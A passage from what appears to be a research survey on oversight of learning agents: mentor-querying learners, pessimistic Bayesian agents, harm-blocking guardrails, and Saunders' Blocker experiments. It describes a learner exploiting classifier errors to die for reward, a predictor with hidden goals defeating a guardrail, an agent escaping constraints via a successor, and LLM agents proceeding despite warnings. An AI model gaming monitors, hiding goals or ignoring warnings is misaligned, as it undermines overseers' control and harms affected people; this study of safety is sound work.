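The mentor follows a fixed policy, which may be imperfect. This is close to what Michael Cohen wanted from Kosoy, a limit on the learner's extra risk that doesn't require the designer to know the overseer's error rate. But the limit doesn't ensure safety if the mentor is unsafe, because even a reckless learner has almost no regret when the mentor would almost certainly cause a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that lack a nearly safe mentor.

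### Local generalization

To act alone, the learner has to draw conclusions about situations in which it never asked. The assumption that allows this is local generalization. For any two situations x and x′,

|μₜ(x, πᵐ(x)) − μₜ(x, πᵐ(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖,

where πᵐ(x) is the mentor's action in x, ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the situations, and L is a constant. The left side is the change in safety, in situation x, from copying what the mentor did in x′. The closer the two situations are, the less safety the learner can lose by copying.

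Plaut and colleagues (2025) compare a 3 mm spot on one X-ray with a 3.1 mm spot on another. If the spots are alike in density and location, the cancer risk is probably about the same, so the doctor's decision about one is a good guide to the other. If L is 0.1 per millimeter, copying that decision reduces safety by at most one percentage point. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, the assumption could fail for an encoding that records only size. A better encoding would place the two spots far apart.

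That answer is correct, but it moves the difficulty to choosing the encoding. Suppose a walking robot can safely step forward when it is 30 cm from a cliff edge but not when it is 10 cm away. Then L is at least 5 per meter, and the guarantee weakens in proportion to L. An encoding that stretches the last half meter before the edge would fix this, but its designer has to know about cliffs. The learner doesn't need to know L or the encoding, but it does need to measure how far the current situation is from the nearest relevant one in its memory, and that distance must reflect real differences in danger.

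### Why rare queries fail in general

Local generalization alone is not enough to prevent catastrophes. Plaut, Zhu and Russell proved that for any learner whose share of queries goes to zero, there are payoffs under which its regret approaches 1. Under those payoffs, the learner almost certainly causes a catastrophe even though the mentor is perfectly safe.

In the proof, situations are random numbers between 0 and 1, and there are two actions. The interval is divided into f equal sections, and a coin toss for each section decides which action is safe there. The safe action has a payoff of 1. The other action's payoff is 1 at both edges of the section and falls to 1 − L/(2f) in the middle, which is the steepest dip that local generalization allows. Because the two actions are equally safe at the edges, each coin toss can come out either way without affecting the neighboring sections, so a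 query in one section gives the agent no information about the next.

If there are no more sections than queries, the learner can ask once in each. If there are as many sections as steps, each mistake does so little harm that even a learner that is always wrong survives with probability at least about e^(−L/2), which is 61% for L = 1. The proof therefore uses a number of sections in between, roughly the square root of the product of the number of queries and T.

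For a million steps and 1,000 queries, this gives about 31,600 sections, at least 97% of which never receive a query. In those sections the learner can only guess, and it guesses wrong about half the time. It takes about 480,000 wrong actions in total, and with L = 1, each raises the chance of catastrophe at that step by about 8 in a million on average. The learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run is therefore about 2%. With 10,000 queries in 100 million steps, that chance falls to about 4 in a million. Knowing L and the full sequence of situations in advance would not help the learner.

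### Mentors with a pattern

The mentor in this proof follows no pattern, since a coin toss decides its action in each section. Real mentors are more predictable, and the positive result assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Learning theory has two standard measures of how simple a class is.

The VC dimension of a class of policies that choose between two actions is the largest number of situations on which the policies can produce every possible combination of actions. Consider the class of rules "brake if the car ahead is closer than c meters", with one rule for each c. At any single distance, some rules brake and others don't. But any rule that brakes at 40 meters also brakes at 20, and the same holds for every other pair of distances, so the VC dimension is 1. In the impossibility proof, the policies can produce every combination over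 all f sections, so the dimension grows without limit as f grows.

The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best possible learner by choosing each situation after seeing the learner's earlier guesses. It is infinite for the braking rules, because the opponent can keep picking a distance in the middle of the range still in doubt and declaring the learner's guess wrong. Each mistake only halves the range, so this can continue forever.

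An opponent like this needs to aim at ever smaller gaps. The third concept, smoothness, prevents this by requiring that no set of situations be more than 1/σ times as likely as under a uniform distribution. If σ is 0.1, situations that make up 1% of the space occur at most 10% of the time. The positive result holds if the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, or if it has a finite VC dimension and the situations are smooth. The second case still requires local generalization. Without it, any departure from the mentor's action could be fatal, and Plaut and colleagues proved that a learner then cannot succeed with few queries.

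### How the learner decides

The algorithm first replaces the class of policies with a finite list that approximates it, and gives each policy on the list the same weight. At each step, the learner does the following:

1. With a small fixed probability, it queries the mentor regardless of the situation, and lowers the weight of every policy that predicted a different action.
2. Otherwise, it draws a policy at random according to the weights and looks up the action that this policy recommends.
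3. It searches its stored answers for situations in which the mentor took that same action. If the nearest one is farther away than a threshold, the learner asks the mentor, follows the answer and stores it.
4. If the nearest one is close enough, it takes the recommended action.

The first two steps are a version of Hedge, an established method for learning from predictions, and they limit how many mistakes the learner makes. The third step limits the loss from each mistake. The learner acts alone only if the mentor took the same action in a nearby situation, so local generalization caps the loss at L times the threshold. The learner may therefore ask for help even in familiar territory. For example, if the mentor always braked near a certain crossing and the drawn policy recommends accelerating there, the learner asks because the nearest example of accelerating is far away.

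The designer sets the threshold and the rate of random queries according to the planned number of steps, T. If situations are lists of n numbers, total regret is at most of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) · log T, and the number of queries grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), up to a logarithmic factor. As desired, regret shrinks to zero as T increases, and the number of queries grows more slowly than T.

### Earning reward as well

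A learner that only avoids catastrophe might still be useless at its task. The 2024 paper also compares the mentor and the learner in the same situations, so it does not measure whether the mentor would have reached better situations. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the result to decision processes with rewards, infinitely many states and irreversible actions. It uses three reductions, each of which turns a solution to an easier problem into a solution to a harder one.

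The first reduction starts with an ordinary learner that receives the right answer after every guess. If the class has Littlestone dimension d, some learner of this kind makes at most d mistakes, however long it runs. If it receives the answer on only k randomly chosen steps out of T, the limit on its expected mistakes rises by a factor of T/k. With 31,600 answers in a million steps, a limit of 5 mistakes rises to about 160.

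The second reduction adds a rule to ask for help in unfamiliar situations, which turns a learner that makes few mistakes into one that avoids catastrophe. Any suitable learner can replace Hedge here.

The third reduction leaves the algorithm unchanged and proves something new about it. The mentor and the learner now start in the same state and go their separate ways for T steps, and regret is the difference between their total rewards. The proof splits this difference by asking what the mentor's actions would earn in the states that the learner visits:

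- The part due to states is what the mentor earns in its own states, minus what the mentor's actions would earn in the learner's states.
- The part due to actions is what the mentor's actions would earn in the learner's states, minus what the learner's own actions earn there.

In the two-action example, everything a learner loses after falling into the trap is due to the state it is in. The forgiving definitions of regret described earlier leave out this loss.

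The proof bounds the part due to states by using the fact that the learner never sees payoffs. The guarantee of avoiding catastrophe holds for every admissible payoff function, so the proof can choose payoffs that represent the chance of staying out of any particular set of states. If the learner were much more likely than the mentor to end up in some set of states, the guarantee would fail for the payoffs chosen for that set. A robot that stands still may avoid every crash, but it does not meet the guarantee because it fails when remaining at the depot counts as the catastrophe. Regret in reward is at most T + 1 times the regret in avoiding catastrophe, which shrinks to zero, so total regret grows more slowly than T.

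### The number of queries

In the 2025 version, the number of queries grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants, the table gives the result for a million steps and the run length at which queries would fall to 1% of steps.

| Dimensions (n) | Queries in a million steps | Share of steps | Run length for a 1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 3% | 10⁸ steps |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10% | 10¹² steps |
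| 10 | 530,000 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ steps |

In one dimension, about 31,600 of the queries are random checks and about 1,000 come from unfamiliar situations. The learner makes on the order of 32 mistakes, each reducing safety by at most a thousandth if L is 1, so its extra chance of catastrophe over the whole run is about 3%. For the same run, the 2024 bounds give about 100,000 queries and an extra risk of about 1%.

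The arrangement is attractive in one or two dimensions, but in ten the learner asks the mentor for help on more than half of its steps. A small color image of 64 by 64 pixels is a list of 12,288 numbers, and with that many dimensions, the formula gives a learner that asks on more than 99.9% of its first million steps. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are only barely sublinear when the number of dimensions is large. These are upper limits, and a learner that stays within a small region of its space will have less to ask about. Plaut and colleagues also expect that starting with a set of recorded examples would reduce the number of queries considerably, because without them the learner has to cover the whole space by asking.

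### What the guarantee takes for granted

The learner must know a class of policies that includes the mentor's. If the mentor's policy is outside the class and the best policy in it is wrong on 1% of steps, the learner could make 10,000 mistakes over a million steps in one dimension, whereas the proof relies on there being only a few dozen. Each mistake could reduce the chance of avoiding a catastrophe by up to a thousandth, so in the worst case 10,000 of them would make a catastrophe nearly certain.

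The learner also aims only to match its mentor. Kosoy's learner can outperform a mediocre advisor because it sees rewards, but this one learns only from the mentor's answers. If the mentor drives safely but slowly, the learner will too. In return, the mentor's risk does not have to be exactly zero.

The assumption that matters most in practice is the perfect measurement of distance, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. Plaut and colleagues call building one a major open problem. (Bayesian learners that act on pessimistic predictions do without such distances, but their calculations are intractable in complex environments.)

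Better versions of today's detectors may not be enough. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, examined detectors that rely on a trained model's uncertainty or on its internal features. A model that distinguishes vans from trucks may be uncertain about a vehicle halfway between the two, even if it was trained on many like it, and confident that a horse is a truck. Its uncertainty measures how hard the choice is, not how unfamiliar the picture is. Methods based on features also err, because an input can lie far from the training examples in the model's features without being unfamiliar. Li and colleagues found that larger models and more data do not remove these errors.

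A learner may also have no internal representation of what has changed. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen et al., 2024) studied this in CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. When the coin is always at the right-hand end during training, agents tend to learn to run right, and they keep doing so when the coin is elsewhere. Asking for help improved performance with every method tested. But the methods that monitored the agent's internal state triggered a request only after the agent had made a mistake, which is too late if the mistake is irreversible. Further analysis suggested that the internal state did not represent the coin at all, so a detector could not use it to tell that the coin had moved.

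### YRC-Bench

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) describes YRC-Bench (short for "yield and request control"), the largest comparison of rules for asking for help. A novice trained on easy tasks faces harder or altered ones, and at each step a coordination policy decides whether the novice or an expert acts. The benchmark has 19 environments: 3 grid mazes, 11 video games and 5 robot-arm tasks. The experts are programs, either trained on the test tasks or written by hand.

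The designer of the coordination policy has no access to the expert or the test tasks beforehand, so Danesh and colleagues choose among candidate policies by simulating the test. They train a deliberately weak copy of the novice and let the real novice play the expert on the training tasks. Each step under the expert's control incurs a penalty equal to a fraction of the expert's average reward per step. If the fraction is 1, a policy that always leaves control to the expert earns about zero after the penalty. The final score combines results for fractions between 0 and 1.

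They compared 23 methods and more than 2,600 policies. The simplest methods always ask the expert for help, never ask, or toss a coin. Another asks at random, at a rate chosen in the simulated test. Five ask when the novice scores low on a measure of confidence, such as the gap in probability between its two most probable actions. Others use Deep SVDD, a detector that learns a boundary around the training data and treats anything outside as unfamiliar. For an upper bound on performance, they trained coordination policies directly on the test tasks with the expert present.

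No method came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Asking at random beat more sophisticated methods in several, and the confidence measures clearly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10. The methods fell furthest short of the upper bound in the robot-arm tasks. On one packing task, the best practical method scored 0.73 and the weakest upper-bound policy scored 0.83. On the other four tasks, the upper-bound policies were ahead by 21% to 40%. Replacing the simulated test with the real one made little difference in most environments. Considering policies richer than a single threshold on a single score helped substantially in 10 environments, which suggests that the thresholds were the main limitation.

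These results are better evidence about average performance than about safety. A learner that asks on a random 30% of steps faces 70% of its dangerous moments alone, but it can still score well if most errors do little harm. The comparison also puts detectors at somewhat of a disadvantage, because Deep SVDD ran with default settings. In a grid maze with a gap in a field of deadly lava, Deep SVDD and one of the confidence measures came close to the upper bound. Danesh and colleagues attribute this to the lava, which separated the moves the novice was sure of from those it was unsure of.

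### Software agents that do not ask

Agents built on large language models can express uncertainty in words, which might make asking for help easier. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with 300 programming and database tasks. Annotators removed or obscured three to five necessary pieces of information in each task, which the agent could recover by asking a simulated human the right questions. Most of the gaps became apparent only after the agent had started work.

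Four leading models of early 2026 solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks within three attempts when given all the information, and 5% to 39% when they had to ask for what was missing. On the programming tasks, their success rates fell from 67–85% to 1–9%. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model on the database tasks, asked for 61% of the missing details, and GPT-5.3-Codex asked for 14%.

These gaps made tasks fail but did no lasting damage. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the question of irreversible harm. Its automated pipeline generated 263 pairs of tasks, along with simulated environments in which agents have tools such as email and bank transfers. In one task of each pair, the agent should act. In the other, a single change, such as a contradictory instruction or a failed tool, means it should refuse or ask. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no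 pair right. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right. On average, the models correctly handled 81% of the tasks where they should act and 59% of those where they should not.

Sometimes the agent noticed the problem too late. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. More often the agent received a warning and went ahead anyway. Among failures where the warning appeared only during the task, 74% came after a tool had returned it. HiL-Bench shows the same pattern in Claude Opus 4.6. In 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment failures, the model recognized in its reasoning that it was stuck but still submitted its work. In the theory, the agent asks for help whenever it crosses the distance threshold. For a language model, asking about a problem is a separate skill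 from noticing it, and a better detector improves only the noticing.

Liu and colleagues also found that the stakes made almost no difference. The models held back correctly in 58.5% of cases when acting would have changed something and in 61.8% when the task was only to produce a report. The algorithm of Plaut, Zhu and Russell also ignores the stakes, because it has no access to payoffs, but it compensates by asking about everything unfamiliar.

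Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, but more capable models are not necessarily better at abstaining. From one generation to the next, Claude models improved at abstaining by 13 percentage points and Gemini models by 22, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek models became better at acting but worse at abstaining.

Training agents specifically to ask for help looks more promising. *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (Wang, He and Lu, 2026) used a learned policy for consulting a human expert in Minecraft, which raised success rates by 32% on tasks of normal difficulty and by nearly 70% on very difficult ones. When no expert is available, an agent can at least stop. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Plaut and colleagues, 2025) reports that letting language-model agents quit selectively makes them safer.

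Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model to ask about gaps in its tasks. The model gained 0.3 points for each question that identified a gap, lost 0.1 for each that didn't, and received a final reward for the share of gaps it found. After training, it asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa, so it had learned more than where database specifications tend to be vague. The method requires a list of the gaps in every training task, which the annotators had because they had made the gaps themselves.

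## Acting on the worst plausible case

A learner that asks for help in unfamiliar situations needs a reliable measure of how unfamiliar a situation is. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a learner that doesn't need one. It keeps many models of how the world might work, assumes the worst of the plausible ones is true, and chooses the plan that does best under that assumption. Plausible models tend to disagree about actions nobody has tried, so the worst case for a new action is usually bad, and the learner avoids it.

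### How the agent chooses

The agent starts with a list of world-models and a list of models of its mentor, and gives each a probability. A world-model may depend on everything that has happened so far, so states need not repeat and mistakes need not be reversible. Rewards and the values of policies lie between 0 and 1. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule.
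2. It keeps the most probable world-models, adding them in order until their combined probability exceeds a fixed share β.
3. It finds each policy's lowest value under any of the kept models, and selects the policy whose lowest value is highest. That value, Y, is the pessimistic value.
4. It draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, according to their probabilities, and works out X, the value of that mentor's policy in that world.
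5. If X is greater than Y plus some random positive noise, or if Y is 0, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent follows its selected policy.

Suppose a delivery robot can either cross a frozen lake or take the road around it, and it has three world-models.

| World-model | Probability | Value of crossing | Value of the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thick ice | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Thick ice under snow | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
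| Thin ice | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |

With β = 0.6, the robot needs both the thick-ice and snow models, which have a total probability of 0.8. Under these models, crossing is worth at least 0.7 and the road at least 0.5, so the robot crosses. With β = 0.95, it needs all three models, so the worst case for crossing falls to 0 and the robot takes the road. A learner that maximized average value would accept a 20% chance of losing the robot and cross, because crossing averages 0.66 and the road 0.55.

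Greater pessimism also makes the robot ask the mentor more often. Suppose the robot gives equal probability to the mentor taking either route, and the noise is uniform between 0 and 2. With β = 0.95, if the robot draws thick ice and a mentor who crosses, X is 0.9 and Y is 0.5, so it asks the mentor when the noise is below 0.4, which has a 20% chance. Over all possible draws, it asks about 8% of the time, compared with 2.5% when β is 0.6. If the mentor crosses and the ice holds, the robot drops the thin-ice model and can cross by itself next time.

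### Three guarantees

Cohen and Hutter proved that the value of the agent's policy eventually approaches or exceeds the mentor's, that the probability of the agent handing control to the mentor falls to 0, and that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event that has never happened before. All three results assume that the true world is on the agent's list.

The guarantee about value relies on a property of Bayesian learning: every wrong model either comes to predict the same future as the true one or loses its probability. Eventually all the kept models make nearly the same predictions about what the agent actually does, so the worst case is close to the truth. Cohen and Hutter give no bound on how long this takes. They also use the forgiving comparison, which starts from the agent's current position, so protection against traps has to come from the guarantee about unprecedented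 events.

The proof of that guarantee uses a twin world, much like the impossibility argument for two actions. For any event E, the twin is identical to the true world until E happens, and then gives zero reward forever. No observation made before E can tell the two apart, so the twin's probability stays a fixed fraction, c, of the true world's. If β is high enough to keep the twin among the plausible models, every plan that causes E has a worst case of 0. The agent then picks another plan or, if every plan is worth 0, hands over to the mentor. The probability that the agent itself is ever the first to cause E is at most

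(1 − β) / (c · w),

where w is the probability that the agent gave the true world at the start. The formula contains w because a run of misleading observations could lower the true world's probability, and the twin's with it, until the twin drops off the list. Such a run is unlikely. The chance that the true world's probability ever falls to a hundredth of its starting value, for example, is at most 1%.

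If w is 1% and the twin is a thousand times less probable than the true world, keeping the risk below 1% requires a β of 0.9999999. With β = 0.95, the formula gives no guarantee, and the robot avoided the ice only because thin ice was already on its list with a probability of 20%. Cohen and Hutter suggest starting with a period in which the mentor makes all the decisions, which could make w quite large. With w close to 1, a β of 0.99999 would be enough.

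The designer doesn't have to describe E, or even think of it, as long as a program could recognize E from the record of actions and observations within the time and memory limits that define the agent's list of models.

Cohen and colleagues prove the curiosity theorem described earlier by using the same device in reverse. Their twin is identical to the true world until the agent has tried some course of action one more time, and then it gives maximal reward forever. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, but it bothered him that he could not settle the question and might be missing something wonderful.

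An agent that maximizes expected value under its beliefs may explore for a while and then stop. In an example by Cohen and colleagues, a familiar action always gives a reward of 0.5. A new action gives 0 until an unknown date, which may never come, and 1 after that. Trying the new action once at the start raises expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. After a failed attempt at step 100, the expected value of trying again is at most 0.46, so the agent gives up. Such an agent's initial beliefs determine whether it stops exploring before it does something fatal.

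### What precedent does not cover

The guarantee allows the mentor to cause the event first. This matters in an example that Cohen and Hutter use to show that the agent does not merely imitate its mentor. Heads earns 1 point, tails earns half a point, and the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time whatever the value of β, which is an improvement. Now let E be the moment when an outside observer becomes 99% sure that the choices favor heads. The mentor acting alone would probably never cause E, but with the agent in charge E happens with probability 1. If β is very close to 1, the agent almost certainly doesn't make the decisive choice, so the mentor must make it, after a long run of the agent's choices has brought the observer close to 99% certainty. The mentor must therefore avoid a catastrophe both when working alone and from whatever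 position the agent has reached when it hands over.

Once E has happened and rewards have continued, this refutes the twin, and the guarantee for E no longer applies. If the mentor runs a red light once without consequences, the agent has one less reason to stop at the next. A second red light is a new event with its own twin, so a very pessimistic agent may still hold back, but the protection weakens with each repetition.

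The guarantee also applies to harmful and useful novelty alike, since the first successful use of a new treatment is as unprecedented as the first fatal overdose. Cohen and Hutter still expect a pessimistic agent to outperform many human mentors, because an agent with β = 0.99 can act on any pattern that is at least 99% likely to be real, and people overlook many such patterns. This is plausible for β = 0.99, but a β of 0.9999999 would prevent the agent from acting on many of these patterns.

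In return, the mentor needs less skill at recognizing danger than an overseer who has to spot a dangerous sequence of actions in time to block it. The mentor only has to act safely when asked. Cohen and Hutter point out that people may never carry out certain dangerous sequences, simply because these are complicated and unfamiliar, and yet may fail to recognize one when a machine begins it.

### Too many worlds, or too few

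If the list contains every world that a computer could simulate, it is hard to argue that the true one is missing, but no computer can work out the exact probabilities for such a list. Planning is also intractable. Cohen and Hutter's algorithm examines every possible sequence of events up to a horizon, which is 459 steps for a discount factor of 0.99 and an accuracy of 0.01. Even with only two actions and two possible outcomes per step, there are about 10²⁷⁶ sequences. They describe the agent as an idealization that could inspire workable approximations.

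A short list of hypotheses makes the calculations easier, but the true one may not be on it. For example, a robot with ten outdated maps gains nothing by assuming that the worst of them is accurate. Less specific hypotheses, like those in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, would help only if the designer left the right facts unspecified.

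### Golden handcuffs

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) make the agent pessimistic in a simpler way. Actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent considers rewards as low as −L possible, for some large L. It maximizes average value rather than worst-case value. After a long period of good rewards, it expects that trying anything new could gain it little and lose it a lot. A mentor takes over whenever the best value the agent expects is −1 or lower, and at random times so that the agent can learn from the mentor's actions.

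The number of steps on which this agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows at most slightly faster than T^(2/3), whereas Cohen and Hutter proved no rate. If L is at least 2^(K + C), the agent's own policy never causes E before a mentor does, and this safety result no longer involves a probability of failure. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes E, and C is an unspecified constant, so each additional bit needed to describe a catastrophe doubles the L required. Ebtekar and Cohen also calculate how many times mentors must have caused an event before the agent's own policy can. If L is 1,000 times the minimum for that event, the number is at least 36.

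This agent needs a lot of its mentors' time. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the schedule used in the proof, random exploration alone puts a mentor in control for about 70% of steps around the millionth step and about 4% around the trillionth. The agent is also not computable. Ebtekar and Cohen add that the agent might build a successor without its constraints, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

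Pessimism can also apply to a model of the mentor. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen and colleagues consider a reward-seeking agent that must stay close to a learned imitation of a trusted person. An ordinary Bayesian imitator gives some probability to strange behavior it cannot rule out, and the agent can exploit this. A pessimistic imitator asks for help in such cases, though the need for human oversight may be permanent.

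### Blocking on the worst credible estimate

Pessimism can also be used to veto another system's actions. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) compare judging an action's risk to the work of a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is correct, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' risk estimates, low estimates from the others can offset a correct warning. If it uses the highest estimate, it never underestimates the risk, but one member with an eccentric theory can block every action.

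Their compromise is to ignore the least credible theories. They rank the theories by probability and keep each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The bound is the highest probability of harm given by any of the kept theories. If α is less than δ times the initial probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the bound never falls below the true probability of harm for any action. A guardrail can then block every action whose bound exceeds a threshold. Unlike a shield, it doesn't need a known model of the world, but the true theory must be among the candidates, and somebody has to supply data about harm.

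Suppose crossing the frozen lake has a 90% chance of harm if the ice is thin and none otherwise. The average risk is 18%, so a guardrail that uses the average risk would allow the crossing at a threshold of 20%. With α = 0.1, the thin-ice theory stays because it has 0.2 of the total probability, and the bound of 90% blocks the crossing. With α = 0.25, the theory is excluded and the bound falls to zero.

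Bengio and colleagues tested the rule on ten slot machines that could explode. Each machine had ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden code determined which of them raised its average payout. A payout above a certain level made the machine explode and ended the game, so profit conflicted with safety. Each game lasted at most 25 pulls, and the researchers averaged results over 10,000 games.

The guardrail rarely blocked anything when α was near 1, and explosions were frequent. Lowering α to near 0 made it block almost everything, so there were few explosions but also little reward. At values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that used the average estimate, sometimes better and sometimes worse. Because all 1,024 possible codes were equally likely at the start, a 95% guarantee in this experiment required an α below about 0.00005, where the agent could do almost nothing.

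The risk threshold also matters. Even a guardrail with access to the hidden code allowed many explosions when it permitted actions with up to a 10% risk, since 25 actions in a row at 10% risk carry a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

The approach offers some protection against tampering with records of harm. The theories "harm has occurred" and "somebody has recorded harm" predict the same data while the records are accurate. With a small enough α, the guardrail keeps both theories, so it can block a first attempt at tampering if the true theory counts tampering as harm. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to limit excessive caution, how to find the most worrying credible theory quickly, and how to stop an agent from learning to exploit errors in the risk estimates.

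*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) develops the guardrail into a proposal for Scientist AI, a system that predicts and explains but has no goals of its own. The paper recommends blocking an action if its estimated probability of harm is too high, or if it would be harmful under any reasonable interpretation of the safety goals.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, ask whether the predictor itself can be trusted. Their guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm too far above the level expected from staying silent. With a threshold of ln 2, it would withhold any answer that more than doubles the odds of harm. A predictor with hidden goals could defeat the guardrail by underestimating harm whenever doing so served those goals. Their theorem gives conditions under which training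 is unlikely to produce such a predictor. The predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and training never rewards it for the consequences of its answers. The conclusion depends on dangerous predictors being rare to begin with, an assumption they support with arguments but not measurements.

The 2026 theorem does not cover mistakes caused by too little data. Its standard of safety is the predictor's ideal Bayesian belief, which averages over theories, so a correct theory with little support can again be outweighed by incorrect ones.

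## A human who blocks harmful actions, and a classifier that takes over

A classifier that predicts harm needs examples of harmful actions, and someone has to supply them without letting the harm happen. In 2017, Saunders and colleagues had a person watch a learner play Atari games and block its catastrophic actions. They then trained a classifier, the Blocker, on the person's decisions and had it take over the blocking. This was the first experiment in what they called human intervention reinforcement learning. The learning algorithms they used are now old, but later researchers have kept using the scheme and the original estimate of the human labor it requires.

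### From the human to the Blocker

Whenever the human replaced a catastrophic action with a safe one, the learner received a penalty instead of its reward. At every step, the software recorded the screen, the proposed action and whether the human had blocked it. Two of the researchers watched the game, which was slowed down so they could keep up. After about four and a half hours, they paused it and trained the Blocker, a small image-recognition network that takes the screen and the proposed action and scores how likely the human would be to block that action. The Blocker then took over from the human, and the game ran at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

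The researchers chose the score above which the Blocker acts to avoid misses, and accepted some false alarms, because a miss lets a catastrophe through while a false alarm blocks one harmless move. A designer can start with a threshold so low that the Blocker stops many harmless actions, then raise it until the learner has enough freedom to learn the task.

Ideally, the Blocker would also learn from the human which safe action to substitute, but the researchers used simpler rules. In Pong, the substitute was always "up". In the shooting game Space Invaders, it was the learner's own action without the shot. In Road Runner, a chase game, the learner had to choose again until the Blocker accepted its choice. The Blocker always allowed the action with the lowest score so that the learner never ran out of options.

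Because the scheme changes only what passes between the learner and the game, it works with any learning algorithm. A Blocker trained on one learner can also oversee another. The Pong Blocker stopped every catastrophe attempted by several learners with different designs, including one previously rewarded for seeking the catastrophe.

### Results in three games

The researchers declared one outcome in each game catastrophic.

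| Game | Catastrophe | Result with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle comes close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | The player shoots its own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | The player loses a life on the first level | 0.0001 deaths per frame, down from 0.005 |

Without oversight, learners caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Blocking did not noticeably slow learning, and the learners still became good at Pong and Space Invaders.

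The catastrophes in those two games are easy to recognize. In Road Runner they are more varied, and the result falls well short of the goal. Deaths fell fiftyfold but still occurred once every 10,000 frames.

### Why the blocking has to continue

A less demanding arrangement would be to penalize catastrophes without blocking them. Saunders and colleagues tested this on learners that a human had initially overseen in the usual way. After that, the learners still received a penalty for each catastrophe, but nothing stopped them from causing one. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than any reward they could earn in a whole game, so causing a catastrophe was never worthwhile. The catastrophe rate should therefore fall quickly to zero after the first few.

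It did not appear to reach zero in any of the games. The Space Invaders result is weaker evidence because the algorithm there capped every reward and penalty at one point, so a penalty could not outweigh the gains.

There were two possible explanations. These learners choose their actions partly at random, so a bad action could come up by chance. Or they could suffer from catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier as it trains on new experience. ("Catastrophic" here refers to the memory loss, not to harm.) To test these explanations, the researchers took a learner that had mastered Pong under the Blocker, switched off randomness and further learning in turn, and counted how often it attempted a catastrophe.

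| Choice of action | Further learning | Attempts per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Partly random | On | 0.012 |
| Always the most probable | On | 0.079 |
| Partly random | Off | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable | Off | 0 |

Removing only the randomness made the learner attempt catastrophic actions more often. Attempts became rarer only when learning stopped, which suggests that forgetting was the main cause. While learning continued, the probability the network gave a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3, long after the learner had mastered the game.

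A learner that avoids a danger stops collecting experience of it, and training on everything else gradually makes it forget the danger. In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders calls this "The Sisyphean Curse of RL" and gives the example of a car that must occasionally run people over to keep remembering not to. The Blocker prevents this because it is no longer trained once it takes over, so it doesn't forget what it learned.

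The test also suggests that blocking might no longer be needed once learning stops, since the learner attempted no harmful actions with both randomness and learning switched off. But this result comes from one learner in one simple game. If the world changes, a learner that no longer updates could meet dangers that its training never covered.

### How reward leads to the Blocker's mistakes

The first serious attempt at Road Runner failed. Deaths were rare early in training, apart from a few spikes, but after 16 million frames the death rate rose almost to that of a learner without oversight.

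The cause was a quirk in the scoring. A death at the right moment makes the player repeat part of the first level, where this learner scored more than it did on the second, so dying could increase its reward. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but random exploration eventually produced a death in a situation unlike the Blocker's training examples, which the Blocker misclassified. The learner received the extra reward, and reinforcement learning then made it more likely to die this way again.

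The learner did not need to know that the Blocker existed to find its mistakes, because whenever a catastrophe earns reward, trial and error becomes a search for them. Longer training gives the learner more time to search. Testing the Blocker on held-out examples from the period when the human was blocking actions is a poor way to detect these mistakes, because those examples come from situations the learner was visiting before the search began.

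To fix the fault, the researchers went through the 20,000 frames of training data, spent only 20 minutes correcting wrong labels, and retrained the Blocker. The average death rate fell twentyfold, from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. However, they discovered the fault by watching the learner die repeatedly, which the scheme is supposed to prevent. With real catastrophes, somebody would have to find the bad labels before the learner caused any harm.

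### What the labels cost

The human's working time is the time per label multiplied by the number of observations to label. Most of these observations are harmless, but the Blocker also needs a certain number of catastrophic ones. Saunders and colleagues therefore split the number of observations in two:

labor = time per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

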